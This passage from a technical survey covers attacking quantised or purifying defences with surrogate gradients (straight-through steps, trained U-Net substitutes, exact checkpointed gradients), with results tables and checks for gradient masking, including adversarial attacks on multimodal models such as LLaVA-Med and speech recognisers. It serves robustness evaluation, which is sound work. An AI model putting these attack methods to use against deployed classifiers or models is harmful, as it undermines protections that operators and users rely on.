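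An evaluator who has the codec's weights should start by using the real codebook lookup on the forward pass and a straight-through gradient for it on the backward pass, with exact derivatives elsewhere. This attack has no temperature to tune. The evaluator can next try a softmax on the backward pass only, then a softmax in both passes. For each input, the evaluator can keep whichever perturbation does the most damage when passed through the real codec.

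### Attacking the embedding before quantisation

An attacker can also avoid the lookup altogether by taking the loss from the encoder's output. For an image $x$ with embeddings $h_1(x),\dots,h_T(x)$, Bhagwatkar and colleagues maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^T \lVert h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\rVert_2^2$$

over perturbations $\delta$ within the budget. The attack needs no label, no codebook and no access to the model that uses the tokens. If that model is a large language model, leaving it out also saves a great deal of computation. Like Feng and colleagues' attack on image search, this attack has to start from a random perturbation.

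They compared this objective with three others that use the quantised vector $q_i$ for the original image, the perturbed image or both. The table gives robust accuracy on Imagenette after 100 steps, for small and large versions of FuseLIP, an image and text model built on TiTok. The paper's verbal descriptions of the two mixed objectives contradict its formulas, and the table follows the formulas.

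| Perturbed image | Original image | Small, 4/255 | Small, 8/255 | Large, 4/255 | Large, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation | Before quantisation | 37.8% | 16.1% | 37.6% | 20.1% |
| Before quantisation | After quantisation | 39.7% | 17.0% | 42.1% | 21.0% |
| After quantisation | Before quantisation | 50.5% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.0% |
| After quantisation | After quantisation | 50.2% | 21.7% | 49.0% | 22.2% |

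Quantising the perturbed image made the attack weaker by up to 13 points. Quantisation changes the gradient as well as the loss value, because the gradient of a squared distance is twice the difference between the two vectors, passed back through the encoder, and quantising either vector changes that difference. Inside a cell, a quantised embedding stays fixed while the unquantised one moves, so the attack uses an out-of-date loss and direction. Bhagwatkar and colleagues are therefore not quite right to state that all four objectives give the same gradient information because they use a straight-through step, and that only the loss value, which their version of PGD uses to pick the best result, differs.

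The embedding attack was much weaker than an attack on the whole system. At 2/255, the large FuseLIP model kept 70.5% accuracy under the embedding attack but only 2.6% under AutoAttack with a straight-through step. At 4/255, it kept 37.6% and 0.0%. The gap was smaller for UniTok, which at 2/255 kept 7.1% under the embedding attack and 0.0% under AutoAttack. An evaluator who reported only the embedding attack could greatly overstate a system's robustness.

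Loughzali and colleagues found a similar gap with an attack that pushed embeddings past the nearest border between codewords. When the system decoded the tokens before classifying the image, this attack left the AUC between 0.85 and 0.92, while an attack on the whole system reduced it almost to zero. Even a large change to an embedding can fail if the decoder and classifier don't respond to changes in that direction. The embedding attack is better suited to making one perturbation that harms many systems, or to producing training examples with less computation.

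Bhagwatkar and colleagues used it in this way to fine-tune UniTok's encoder on the ImageNet training set, so that original and attacked images would have similar embeddings. After training with perturbations of up to 8/255, the tokeniser kept 82.7% accuracy on Imagenette under AutoAttack at 4/255. Loughzali and colleagues' encoder fine-tuning failed completely against a similar end-to-end attack, but they trained on only 128 images, so their result does not refute Bhagwatkar and colleagues' result. The 82.7% figure is reliable only if the straight-through step is a good surrogate for the fine-tuned tokeniser.

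### Changed tokens and actual harm

The number of tokens changed by an attack on a tokeniser can be almost useless for telling whether the attack succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted changed tokens for 500 ImageNet photographs, each of which TiTok represents with 128 tokens. At 4/255, successful attacks on the two FuseLIP models changed an average of 127 tokens, and failed attacks changed 125 in the small model and 126 in the large one. At 2/255, the counts for the small model differed more, with about 125 changed tokens in successful attacks and 77 in failed ones.

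This fits the worked example, where every token changed but the output barely did, and Feng and colleagues' point about neighbouring codewords with almost the same meaning. An objective that rewards changed tokens also gives no further reward once an embedding crosses the nearest border, though the attack may need to move it much further.

Loughzali and colleagues tested this with two versions of their border attack. One stopped rewarding movement after a token had changed, and the other kept rewarding it. The table gives the results at 2/255 for a classifier that reads the quantised features without decoding them.

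| Tokeniser | Tokens changed, reward stops | Tokens changed, reward continues | AUC, no attack | AUC, reward stops | AUC, reward continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0.919 | 0.868 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.721 |
| VQ-16 | 96.7% | 98.0% | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| FSQ | 96.5% | 80.6% | 0.855 | 0.764 | 0.769 |

For MedITok, a tokeniser trained on medical images, the two versions changed almost the same number of tokens but did very different amounts of damage. The version that kept pushing the embeddings moved them about twice as far. But moving the embeddings further doesn't guarantee damage, since VQ-16's AUC hardly changed under either version.

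The same contrast appeared in LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model that uses MedITok. At 8/255, both versions changed nearly all the tokens. The model still answered 98% of questions correctly when the reward stopped at the border, but only 1% when the reward continued beyond it. Random noise of the same size changed 75% of tokens and was harmless. The test covered only 20 images from each dataset, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling chance.

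### Speech tokenisers and radio classifiers

Two further papers from November 2026 obtain gradients for attacks on quantised models in different ways. The first, *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), attacks continuous representations before quantisation, much as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with images. In its threat model, the attacker cannot see inside the target, so the gradients come from substitutes: the encoder of the speech tokeniser S3Tokenizer, the encoders of HuBERT and Whisper, and a standard set of frequency features. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the original and altered speech in all four at once. It takes 500 steps at a budget of 8/255, with a penalty on changes that listeners would notice.

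On recordings of one English speaker, the attack raised the average word error rate of nine recognisers from 2.5% to 61.3%, while random noise at a similar level raised it to 3.4%. Two of the nine, HuBERT and Whisper, were used to build the attack, but it also affected commercial systems that were not. The error rate of GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, for example, rose from 2.2% to 46.1%.

The attack changed 99.7% of S3Tokenizer's tokens without differentiating through its codebook. The relative change grew from 0.15 in the waveform to 1.52 at the encoder's output, enough to move nearly every vector into a different codebook cell. But Zhang and colleagues argue that tokens can change without the content changing. In a related test, random noise with the same energy as the attack changed 56% of the tokens, and they suggest that recognisers can often still recover the words despite such changes.

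They also tested whether quantisation protects the downstream model. Using the StableToken tokeniser, they trained a small language model to identify spoken commands from features taken before or after the quantisation lookup. Under attack, its score fell from 96.7 to 35.0 with features from before the lookup and from 91.0 to 27.9 with features from after it. The lookup provided no protection here, even though the attack did not use its derivative. The experiment does not compare surrogates for the lookup, because the attack passed no gradient through one.

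The other paper, *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026), does not make clear which gradient its attack used. It tests defences for networks that identify which of six methods a radio transmitter used to encode its data. One defence puts a codebook of 128 codewords inside the classifier. Under white-box PGD at a budget of 0.1, the quantised classifier kept about 90% accuracy, compared with about 33% for the same design without a codebook.

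Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic do not state how the attack passed gradients through the codebook, and they mention Gumbel-softmax only for training. Some gradient probably reached the input, because accuracy fell from 99.47%, but it may have been a poor one if the relaxation was steep or noisy. The quantiser also picks codewords at random, with distance-dependent probabilities, and the paper does not mention averaging over draws. Without a stated surrogate and EOT, the 90% is weak evidence of robustness.

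Their second defence cleans the signal with a separate quantised encoder and decoder before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Accuracy stayed above 95% under small and medium perturbations. The attack appears to have used the gradient of the classifier alone, with the cleaning step added afterwards. If so, this is the same kind of test as Prescott and colleagues' PGD on the recogniser alone, and the result applies only to an attacker who does not know about the defence. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic could test both defences properly with their existing networks by using a straight-through step at the codebook, exact gradients through the encoder and decoder, and an average over several draws of the codewords.

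## Training a substitute network or computing the exact gradient

Handwritten surrogates work well for steps with a short formula, such as rounding or counting. A learned image codec, a chain of random image filters or a cleaning process with hundreds of stages has no such formula, and the identity is a poor surrogate when the output doesn't follow the input pixel by pixel. An attacker can instead train a network to imitate the step and use it on the backward pass. If the step consists of differentiable operations, the attacker can also compute its exact gradient, although this may take a lot of memory and time. The exact gradient works better in most published comparisons, but in one well-documented case it was no better than random noise.

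### Training on inputs and outputs

The attacker runs the real step $g$ on many images and fits a network $s_\phi$ with weights $\phi$ to the results:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \lVert s_\phi(x_i+\eta_i) - g(x_i+\eta_i)\rVert_1$$

The noise $\eta_i$ is about as large as an adversarial perturbation, so the network trains on inputs like those it will receive during the attack. The attacker then uses the network's Jacobian as $J_s$ in BPDA.

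In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues trained U-Nets as substitutes for image codecs. A U-Net shrinks an image, processes it and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Training took 20 passes through the data. In each pass, the network processed every batch four times, three times with added noise and once without. They trained each U-Net on the same images that they later attacked, which is fair because an attacker already has those images.

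In Räber and colleagues' formula, the attack takes the classifier's gradient at the U-Net's output, whereas standard BPDA takes it at the real codec's output. If their code follows the formula, repeating the experiment with standard BPDA might give a stronger attack.

Producing the training pairs can account for most of the computing time. This step is quick for a codec that processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, but when Räber and colleagues tried the same method on a slow cleaning process based on a diffusion model, the experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours.

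### Why a close imitation can have the wrong derivative

Suppose that the real step returns its input unchanged, so its derivative is 1, and that the trained network computes

$$s(x) = x + 0.002\,\sin(1000x)$$

The network's error is at most 0.002, about half a grey level. But its derivative is $1+2\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative for a third of all inputs. An attack using this network would move about a third of the pixels in the wrong direction. The function $s(x)=x+0.1$ is wrong by 25 grey levels everywhere, but its derivative is exactly right.

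BPDA uses only the surrogate's derivative, so a low training error is weak evidence that the surrogate will work. The evidence is weakest when the error is larger than the changes an attacker can cause in the output, because the network may then have learned to approximate the output without learning how a perturbation changes it.

### Three gradients for the same codecs

Räber and colleagues placed each codec in front of a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet and compared several gradients. Hyperprior and ELIC are learned codecs trained to keep the pixel error low. HiFiC is also trained to produce realistic pictures, so it fills in plausible texture where compression has removed the original. CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 4/255. In the third column, the attacker doesn't know about the codec.

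| Codec | No attack | Classifier alone | Exact gradient | Identity | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
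| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |

The exact gradient gave the strongest attack on HiFiC, CRDR and, narrowly, ELIC. It had no effect against Hyperprior, while the U-Net broke that defence almost completely. The U-Net also worked better on JPEG, where the "exact" gradient is the gradient of Shin and Song's smooth rounding.

The comparison is uneven, because the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the exact and identity attacks for only 10. Räber and colleagues also report how the exact gradient performs with more steps, on 5,000 images. These are the results for CRDR with high realism, which scored 62.02% on those images without an attack:

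| Steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% | 4.06% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% | 2.54% |
| 200 | 19.94% | 7.46% | 1.84% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |

With 100 steps each, the exact gradient reduced CRDR to 20.84% and the U-Net reduced it to 47.62%, so the U-Net was much further behind than in the main comparison. At 16/255, the U-Net seemed to do better than the exact gradient, with 7.98% against 13.93%. Räber and colleagues suggest that large perturbations produce unusual images on which the true gradient is less useful. The U-Net's extra steps are a simpler explanation, since the exact gradient reached 2.54% after 100 steps.

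The same probably applies to JPEG. After 400 steps, the smooth-rounding gradient reduced accuracy to 0.26% at 4/255, well below the U-Net's 5.19%.

### The noise-gradient control

More steps did not help against Hyperprior, which still had 78.92% accuracy after 400 steps. To test whether Hyperprior's gradient contained any useful information, Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient with a random vector and reran the attack.

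| Gradient, 400 steps | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior's own | 79.06% | 78.92% | 79.18% | 77.84% |
| Random vector | 79.10% | 79.22% | 78.74% | 76.58% |

Accuracy without an attack was 79.20%. The real gradient helped the attack no more than noise did, so the high accuracy came from gradient masking. The control needs no substitute network and takes no longer than an ordinary attack.

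Räber and colleagues don't explain what went wrong with this gradient, but rounding is the most likely cause. Hyperprior rounds its compressed representation, and if the software differentiated that rounding literally, the gradient was exactly zero. The code for the other learned codecs may already use a straight-through estimator there. Printing the size of the gradient would confirm or rule out this explanation. If rounding is the cause, the best remedy is probably to use a straight-through estimator for the rounding and exact derivatives for the rest of the codec, as for the image tokenisers in the previous section, though Räber and colleagues did not test this.

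The ranking therefore reverses mainly because only Hyperprior's gradient was broken. Hyperprior was also easier to approximate. It lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about two points, while HiFiC lowered it by 19, so Hyperprior's output was presumably closer to its input. When a codec generates new texture, the fine detail in its output no longer corresponds to individual input pixels, so the identity is a poor surrogate. The texture is also hard for a U-Net to learn.

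The results followed the same pattern with a vision transformer classifier. The exact gradient left Hyperprior at 80.51%, while both substitutes reduced it to below 2%. For HiFiC and CRDR, the exact gradient was again the strongest of the three.

### The dispute over realistic reconstruction

Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction gives real robustness and doesn't merely mask the gradient. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, CRDR kept 19.22% accuracy with high realism and 7.68% with low realism. The low-realism version also had lower clean accuracy, but the high-realism version still kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%. High realism didn't make the loss rougher around attacked images either. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.316 with high realism and 0.334 with low realism.

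But the classifier alone scored 0.054 on the same measurement. Both versions of CRDR therefore made the loss about six times as rough, which suggests that both mask the gradient to some extent. Räber and colleagues point out that CRDR fails at large budgets, where a model with masked gradients might still appear robust. That failure shows that CRDR's gradient carries some information, but it doesn't show that the attack finds most of the adversarial examples at 4/255.

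In another experiment, they attacked high-realism CRDR using the gradient of the same codec at a lower realism setting. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 21.18%, compared with 24.32% using the codec's own gradient. This suggests that the exact gradient doesn't always produce the strongest attack, and that a related model can work better without any training. They don't report combining this change with 400 steps, so 19.22% may not be the lowest accuracy their methods could reach.

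Räber and colleagues also put high-realism CRDR in front of 11 of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on a public leaderboard. It lowered accuracy under attack at 4/255 for all 11, by 3.9 to 6.0 points. If realistic reconstruction removed perturbations regardless of the classifier, it should have helped at least some of them. They suggest that the codec may discard features that these classifiers depend on, or that the classifiers may have become too specialised in the kind of noise that PGD produces. Their results show that realism makes a codec harder to attack with current methods, but tests with stronger attacks are needed to support the claim of inherent robustness.

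### Attacking a shorter version of the step

Some defences repeat the same operation many times. Räber and colleagues compressed each image with JPEG 50 times before classifying it. They attacked this defence with perturbations of up to 8/255, computing the gradient through different numbers of repetitions. Accuracy without an attack was 69.92%.

| Repetitions in the attack's gradient | Accuracy |
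|---|---|
| 50 | 67.92% |
| 25 | 65.74% |
| 10 | 58.76% |
| 5 | 43.56% |
| 1 | 7.10% |

The gradient through one repetition of the compression was excellent, but the gradient through all 50 was nearly useless. The smooth rounding function probably explains this. It passes almost no gradient to coefficients that an earlier compression has already rounded, so each further repetition shrinks the gradient. The image changes little after the first compression, so one repetition is a good surrogate for all 50.

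### Random image transformations

The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) defence applies ten randomly chosen operations to each image, such as blurring, cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression. Its original evaluation used BPDA, with a small network trained to approximate each operation. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defence and compared those networks' gradients with gradients obtained in other ways. They attacked Imagenette images using 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

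| Gradient | Full set of operations | Differentiable operations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact | Not available | 26.06% |
| Exact where possible, trained networks elsewhere | 25.24% | Not applicable |

The trained networks did worse than the identity function, which needs no training. The remaining accuracy on the full defence fell by more than half when the attack used real derivatives wherever they existed. The "differentiable" set includes JPEG and colour reduction, for which Sitawarin and colleagues used the smooth rounding function in both the forward and backward passes.

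They give four possible reasons for the networks' failure:

- Each output pixel depended only on input pixels at most 11 positions away. Cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move its content much further than that.
- Training may have stopped at a poor solution.
- The networks learned from untouched images, but in the attack most of them received images that other operations had already changed.
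- The attack multiplied the derivatives of several networks together, so one bad approximation could spoil the whole gradient.

The training error may also have been misleading. Sitawarin and colleagues report a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel for every network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error could still be close to 0.1, which is larger than the attacker's budget of 0.063.

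A different training loss might help. Instead of matching outputs, the attacker could match the change that a small perturbation $\eta$ causes:

$$\left\lVert \left[s_\phi(x+\eta)-s_\phi(x)\right] - \left[g(x+\eta)-g(x)\right]\right\rVert_2^2$$

This loss penalises errors in the response to a perturbation, but not errors that stay the same when the input changes. If the step is random, both runs of $g$ would need the same random draw. Neither Sitawarin and colleagues nor Räber and colleagues tried this loss, so its value is untested.

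Even an attack that uses exact gradients can overestimate the robustness of this kind of defence. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a defence made only of differentiable operations, and it kept 70.79% accuracy under ordinary EOT with exact gradients. Their improved attack reduced this to 6.34%. The improvements made the gradients from different random draws agree more closely or averaged out their differences over many steps. For example, keeping the order of the operations fixed within each attack step, with no other change to the baseline attack, lowered accuracy to 51.44%.

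### A substitute that learned its training images

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, proposed a defence that changes each image to fool a separate small network, moving pixels by up to 0.2, and then passes the altered image to the main classifier. They trained a network to imitate this process on CIFAR-10. The imitation fitted the training images well but generalised poorly to new ones, and attacks that used it lowered accuracy by less than one point. Training on the images under attack, as Räber and colleagues did, avoids this generalisation problem.

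The identity approximation also became weaker as the defence changed images more. Xiao and Zheng varied the small network's training and measured the largest pixel difference between an image and the average of its altered versions.

| Training of the small network | Average distance | Accuracy under identity BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 30.6% |
| 5 passes | 0.067 | 46.4% |
| 20 passes | 0.136 | 62.9% |
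| Adversarial training | 0.272 | 80.5% |

They interpret the rising accuracy as greater robustness, but it could equally reflect a worsening surrogate. A simple transfer attack, which used adversarial examples made for a different classifier, reduced the final defence's accuracy to 78.1%, while the best BPDA attack reduced it only to 80.2%. As with the audio codecs, the attack with less information did better, so BPDA was missing adversarial examples.

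### Why evaluators use the identity for diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. Diffusion-based purifiers add random noise to an input to mask any adversarial perturbation, then use the model to remove the noise. DiffPure, from 2022, is the best-known example. Most of these purifiers are differentiable at every step, so in principle PGD can use their exact gradient.

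Memory is the main obstacle to computing the exact gradient, because software normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, and DiffPure uses dozens of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB model that needs up to 25 GB for only five steps.

The identity approximation avoids this problem, as it did with PixelDefend. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports that most designers of diffusion purifiers treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack. But these purifiers generate new detail, as HiFiC does, so small changes to the input often don't appear in the output.

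The DiffPure paper uses the adjoint method instead. This method treats denoising as a differential equation and gets the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, using little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim replaced the diffusion purifier on the backward pass with a version that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Like the single JPEG compression, this surrogate needs no training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the last column, the attacker differentiates through the defence itself where memory allows, and otherwise through the version with fewer steps.

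| Defence | BPDA | Gradient through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.18% | 0.00% |

DiffPure had kept 74.38% accuracy under attacks that used the adjoint method. The adjoint method made another defence, SODEF, appear to improve robustness, with 57.76% accuracy compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone. When the attack used ordinary backpropagation through the defence, accuracy was only 49.28%, so adding SODEF had made the classifier less robust.

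### Exact gradients with little memory

Checkpointing computes the exact gradient by saving only the image at each step and repeating the rest of the calculation when needed. If $D$ is one denoising step, $x_t$ the image before it and $z_t$ its random noise, then $x_{t-1}=D(x_t,z_t)$. The attacker runs the purifier once and stores every $x_t$ and $z_t$. The backward pass starts from the classifier's gradient $v_0$ at the purified image and computes

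$$v_t = \left(\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} v_{t-1}$$

one step at a time. For each $t$, the software repeats that denoising step, computes its derivative and then frees the memory. It has to reuse the stored noise, since fresh noise would give the gradient of a different run.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) applied this to purifiers with up to 1,500 steps. GPU memory stayed constant, and the calculation took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, which ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so storing 1,500 images and their noise takes only about 37 MB.

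They then ran BPDA and the exact gradient against the same purifiers, with 100 steps, 20 EOT draws per step and a budget of 8/255. They tested 510 images, combining the predictions from 50 random purifications of each.

| Purifier | No attack | BPDA with EOT | Exact gradient with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
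| Energy-based model | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

This is the clearest evidence against using the identity for these defences, because both attacks used the same number of steps and draws. It also supports the shorter surrogate. Lee and Kim's 46.84% for DiffPure is only about five points above the exact gradient's 41.76%, although the two experiments used different images and numbers of steps. An evaluator who can't compute exact gradients can therefore get most of the benefit from a shortened purifier.

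The energy-based model needs a qualification. It cleans an image by repeatedly moving it along the gradient of a network $U$:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^{(k)}) + \eta z_k$$

If the network uses piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, $\nabla U$ is constant within each region and jumps at the borders. Its derivative is zero within each region, so the exact gradient of the whole process equals the identity approximation there. Du and colleagues trained a version with smooth activations, and the 6.08% applies to that version. They report 53.5% for the original network, close to the smooth version's 49.80% under BPDA. The smooth network might serve as a surrogate for attacking the original.

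### Randomness after the gradient is right

An attacker with exact gradients still has to deal with the purifier's random draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all the draws, as EOT does, can weaken an attack. They proposed concentrating on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

When a defence is random, its measured accuracy also depends on how evaluators count successful attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack with low memory use, reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues repeated the attack, tested each saved image on 50 fresh purifications, and measured 61.57% accuracy. They warn that counting an image as broken after its first misclassification can make an attack on a random defence look stronger than it is.

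That stricter count suits a defence whose typical prediction matters, but it overstates the defence's robustness if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the apparent robustness of diffusion models to inaccurate gradients and tests with a single purification, and report that it collapses when the attacker can resubmit images. *TARO* (2026) ran Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack on two standard diffusion purifiers and measured 0.0% accuracy for both. That attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so its result isn't comparable with the figures at 8/255.

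*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the purifier's actual random draws, which is more knowledge than the usual white-box setting allows. It concludes that diffusion-based purifiers depend on randomness to evade attacks and do little to remove perturbations.

This randomness is a particular problem for a trained substitute, because one network has to approximate many possible outputs. Räber and colleagues attacked a diffusion purifier using gradients from a U-Net substitute. At 8/255 the attack had no effect, with 68 of 100 images classified correctly before it and 69 after. At 64/255, a very large budget, the attack reduced accuracy to 12%, compared with 27% for random noise. They conclude that the U-Net's gradients carried no usable signal, but a 15-point gap on 100 images suggests a weak signal.

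They also computed the gradient directly through a version with nine denoising steps. At 8/255, this reduced accuracy to about 20%, but each high-end GPU could process only 16 images a day.

### Purification defences since 2025

Designers of purification defences still report results against BPDA with EOT, though some add stronger attacks. *VideoPure* (2025) tested its defence for video classifiers using BPDA, with and without EOT, and DiffAttack's more accurate gradients. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) used Lee and Kim's shorter process in its main experiments and BPDA with EOT in an additional test.

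*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* used BPDA with EOT because exact gradients would take too much computation. It ran the attack on 240 recordings, with 20 steps and eight draws per step. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list this attack as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. They differentiated through one fast diffusion purifier and tested the resulting images on other purifiers, including ones based on filtering and compression. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the images fooled these other systems 80.4% of the time on average. An evaluator can therefore attack a slow purifier without differentiating through it.

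A comparison in *PurSAMERE* illustrates how attacking defences with different gradients can distort the results. The paper reports 67.9% accuracy for its own defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 200 steps of identity BPDA, and lists 42.2% for DiffPure under an attack labelled BPDA with EOT. The DiffPure figure comes from *ADBM* (2024), which criticises earlier evaluations for failing to compute the full gradient. It is close to the 41.76% that Du and colleagues measured for DiffPure with exact gradients, and far from the 86.08% they measured with the identity. DiffPure therefore almost certainly faced a much stronger attack than PurSAMERE did.

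PurSAMERE searches for a cleaner image within a set distance of the input. As that limit grew from 2 to 3, its accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA rose from 48.17% to 69.08%, while its clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 85.68%. A perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel has a length of 1.74 in the same units, so the purifier can move an image further than the attacker can. As in Xiao and Zheng's experiment, the rise could come from real robustness or from the identity becoming a worse surrogate for the purifier.

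The paper justifies using the identity by arguing that projection, clipping and iterative optimisation make the purifier hard to differentiate. But projection and clipping have ordinary derivatives almost everywhere, and the purifier takes only 232 steps. Du and colleagues computed exact gradients through 1,500 steps of an energy-based purifier that also moves images along a network's gradient. The same attack on PurSAMERE looks practical, and it would show how much of the 67.9% remains when the attacker uses exact gradients.

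## Telling a failed approximation from a robust model

A model may keep high accuracy under a surrogate-gradient attack because few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, or because the attack missed them. The second explanation has often proved right. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle of more than a decade in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It counts adversarial training among the defences that have withstood these attacks, but notes that the method scales poorly to larger models and protects only against the kind of attack used in training.

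Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

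An attacker with more steps, more knowledge or a larger budget can do everything a more restricted attacker can, so a well-run attack with these advantages should never do worse than one without them. If it does, it is missing adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues caution that the five signs may not cover every case. The checks below include all five, ordered roughly from least work to most.

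### Does the loss move?

The evaluator records the loss and the size of the gradient at every step, which takes almost no extra computation. A flat loss with a gradient of exactly zero means an untreated hard step or a rounding error kept the attack from starting. A short flat stretch is normal when the real hard step stays in the forward pass, as in the two-pixel example, where the loss rose only at the third step. In a full image, some pixels should cross a jump at almost every step, so the average loss over many images should rise early.

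A loss that fluctuates without a trend also suggests that the gradients are not guiding the attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observed this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* when they attacked k-winners-take-all, a defence whose layers keep their $k$ largest outputs and set the rest to zero. The loss fluctuated widely during 400 steps of PGD, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they moved an image along a random direction, the loss stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient was correct on each plateau but contained no information about the next one.

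A rising loss shows that the attack is making progress, but the attack may still be far from the worst case. The loss may also be a poor measure of success. Tramèr and colleagues found evaluations whose loss was so badly chosen that even a perfect optimiser could have failed to produce adversarial examples.

### Does an unlimited budget bring accuracy to zero?

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 per pixel lets the attacker turn any image into any other, including a correctly classified image of another class. The true robust accuracy of any useful classifier is then zero, so any accuracy that remains is due to the attack failing. A budget of 0.5 is almost as informative, because the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so its true robust accuracy is at most 10% if there are ten equally common classes.

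Smaller budgets belong in the same test. Accuracy should fall, or at least never rise, as the budget grows.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found a clear failure. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot from 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images. One training set contained only clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other also included artificial borderline marks. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-20 network under several attacks. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The "repaired" columns use a different loss.

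| Budget | Clear marks: one step | Clear marks: PGD | Clear marks: AutoPGD, repaired | Borderline marks: PGD | Borderline marks: AutoPGD | Borderline marks: AutoPGD, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 16.6% | 64.5% | 0% |
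| 255/255 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

Three warning signs appear in the unrepaired columns. With an unlimited budget, PGD left 16.6% accuracy on the first network, which was trained with borderline marks, and 100% on the second. A single step reduced the second network's accuracy to 0%. Under AutoPGD, accuracy on the first network rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255.

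These networks contain no hard step. The problem was in the softmax, which turns the two class scores into probabilities. For one image the scores were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$. The software rounded this to 0, so the gradient of the usual loss was exactly zero, as in the saturated binary networks described earlier. On the network trained with clear marks, this happened at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubble images tested. A single-step attack should therefore have failed too. Mahmood and colleagues don't explain why it succeeded, but a random start is one possibility.

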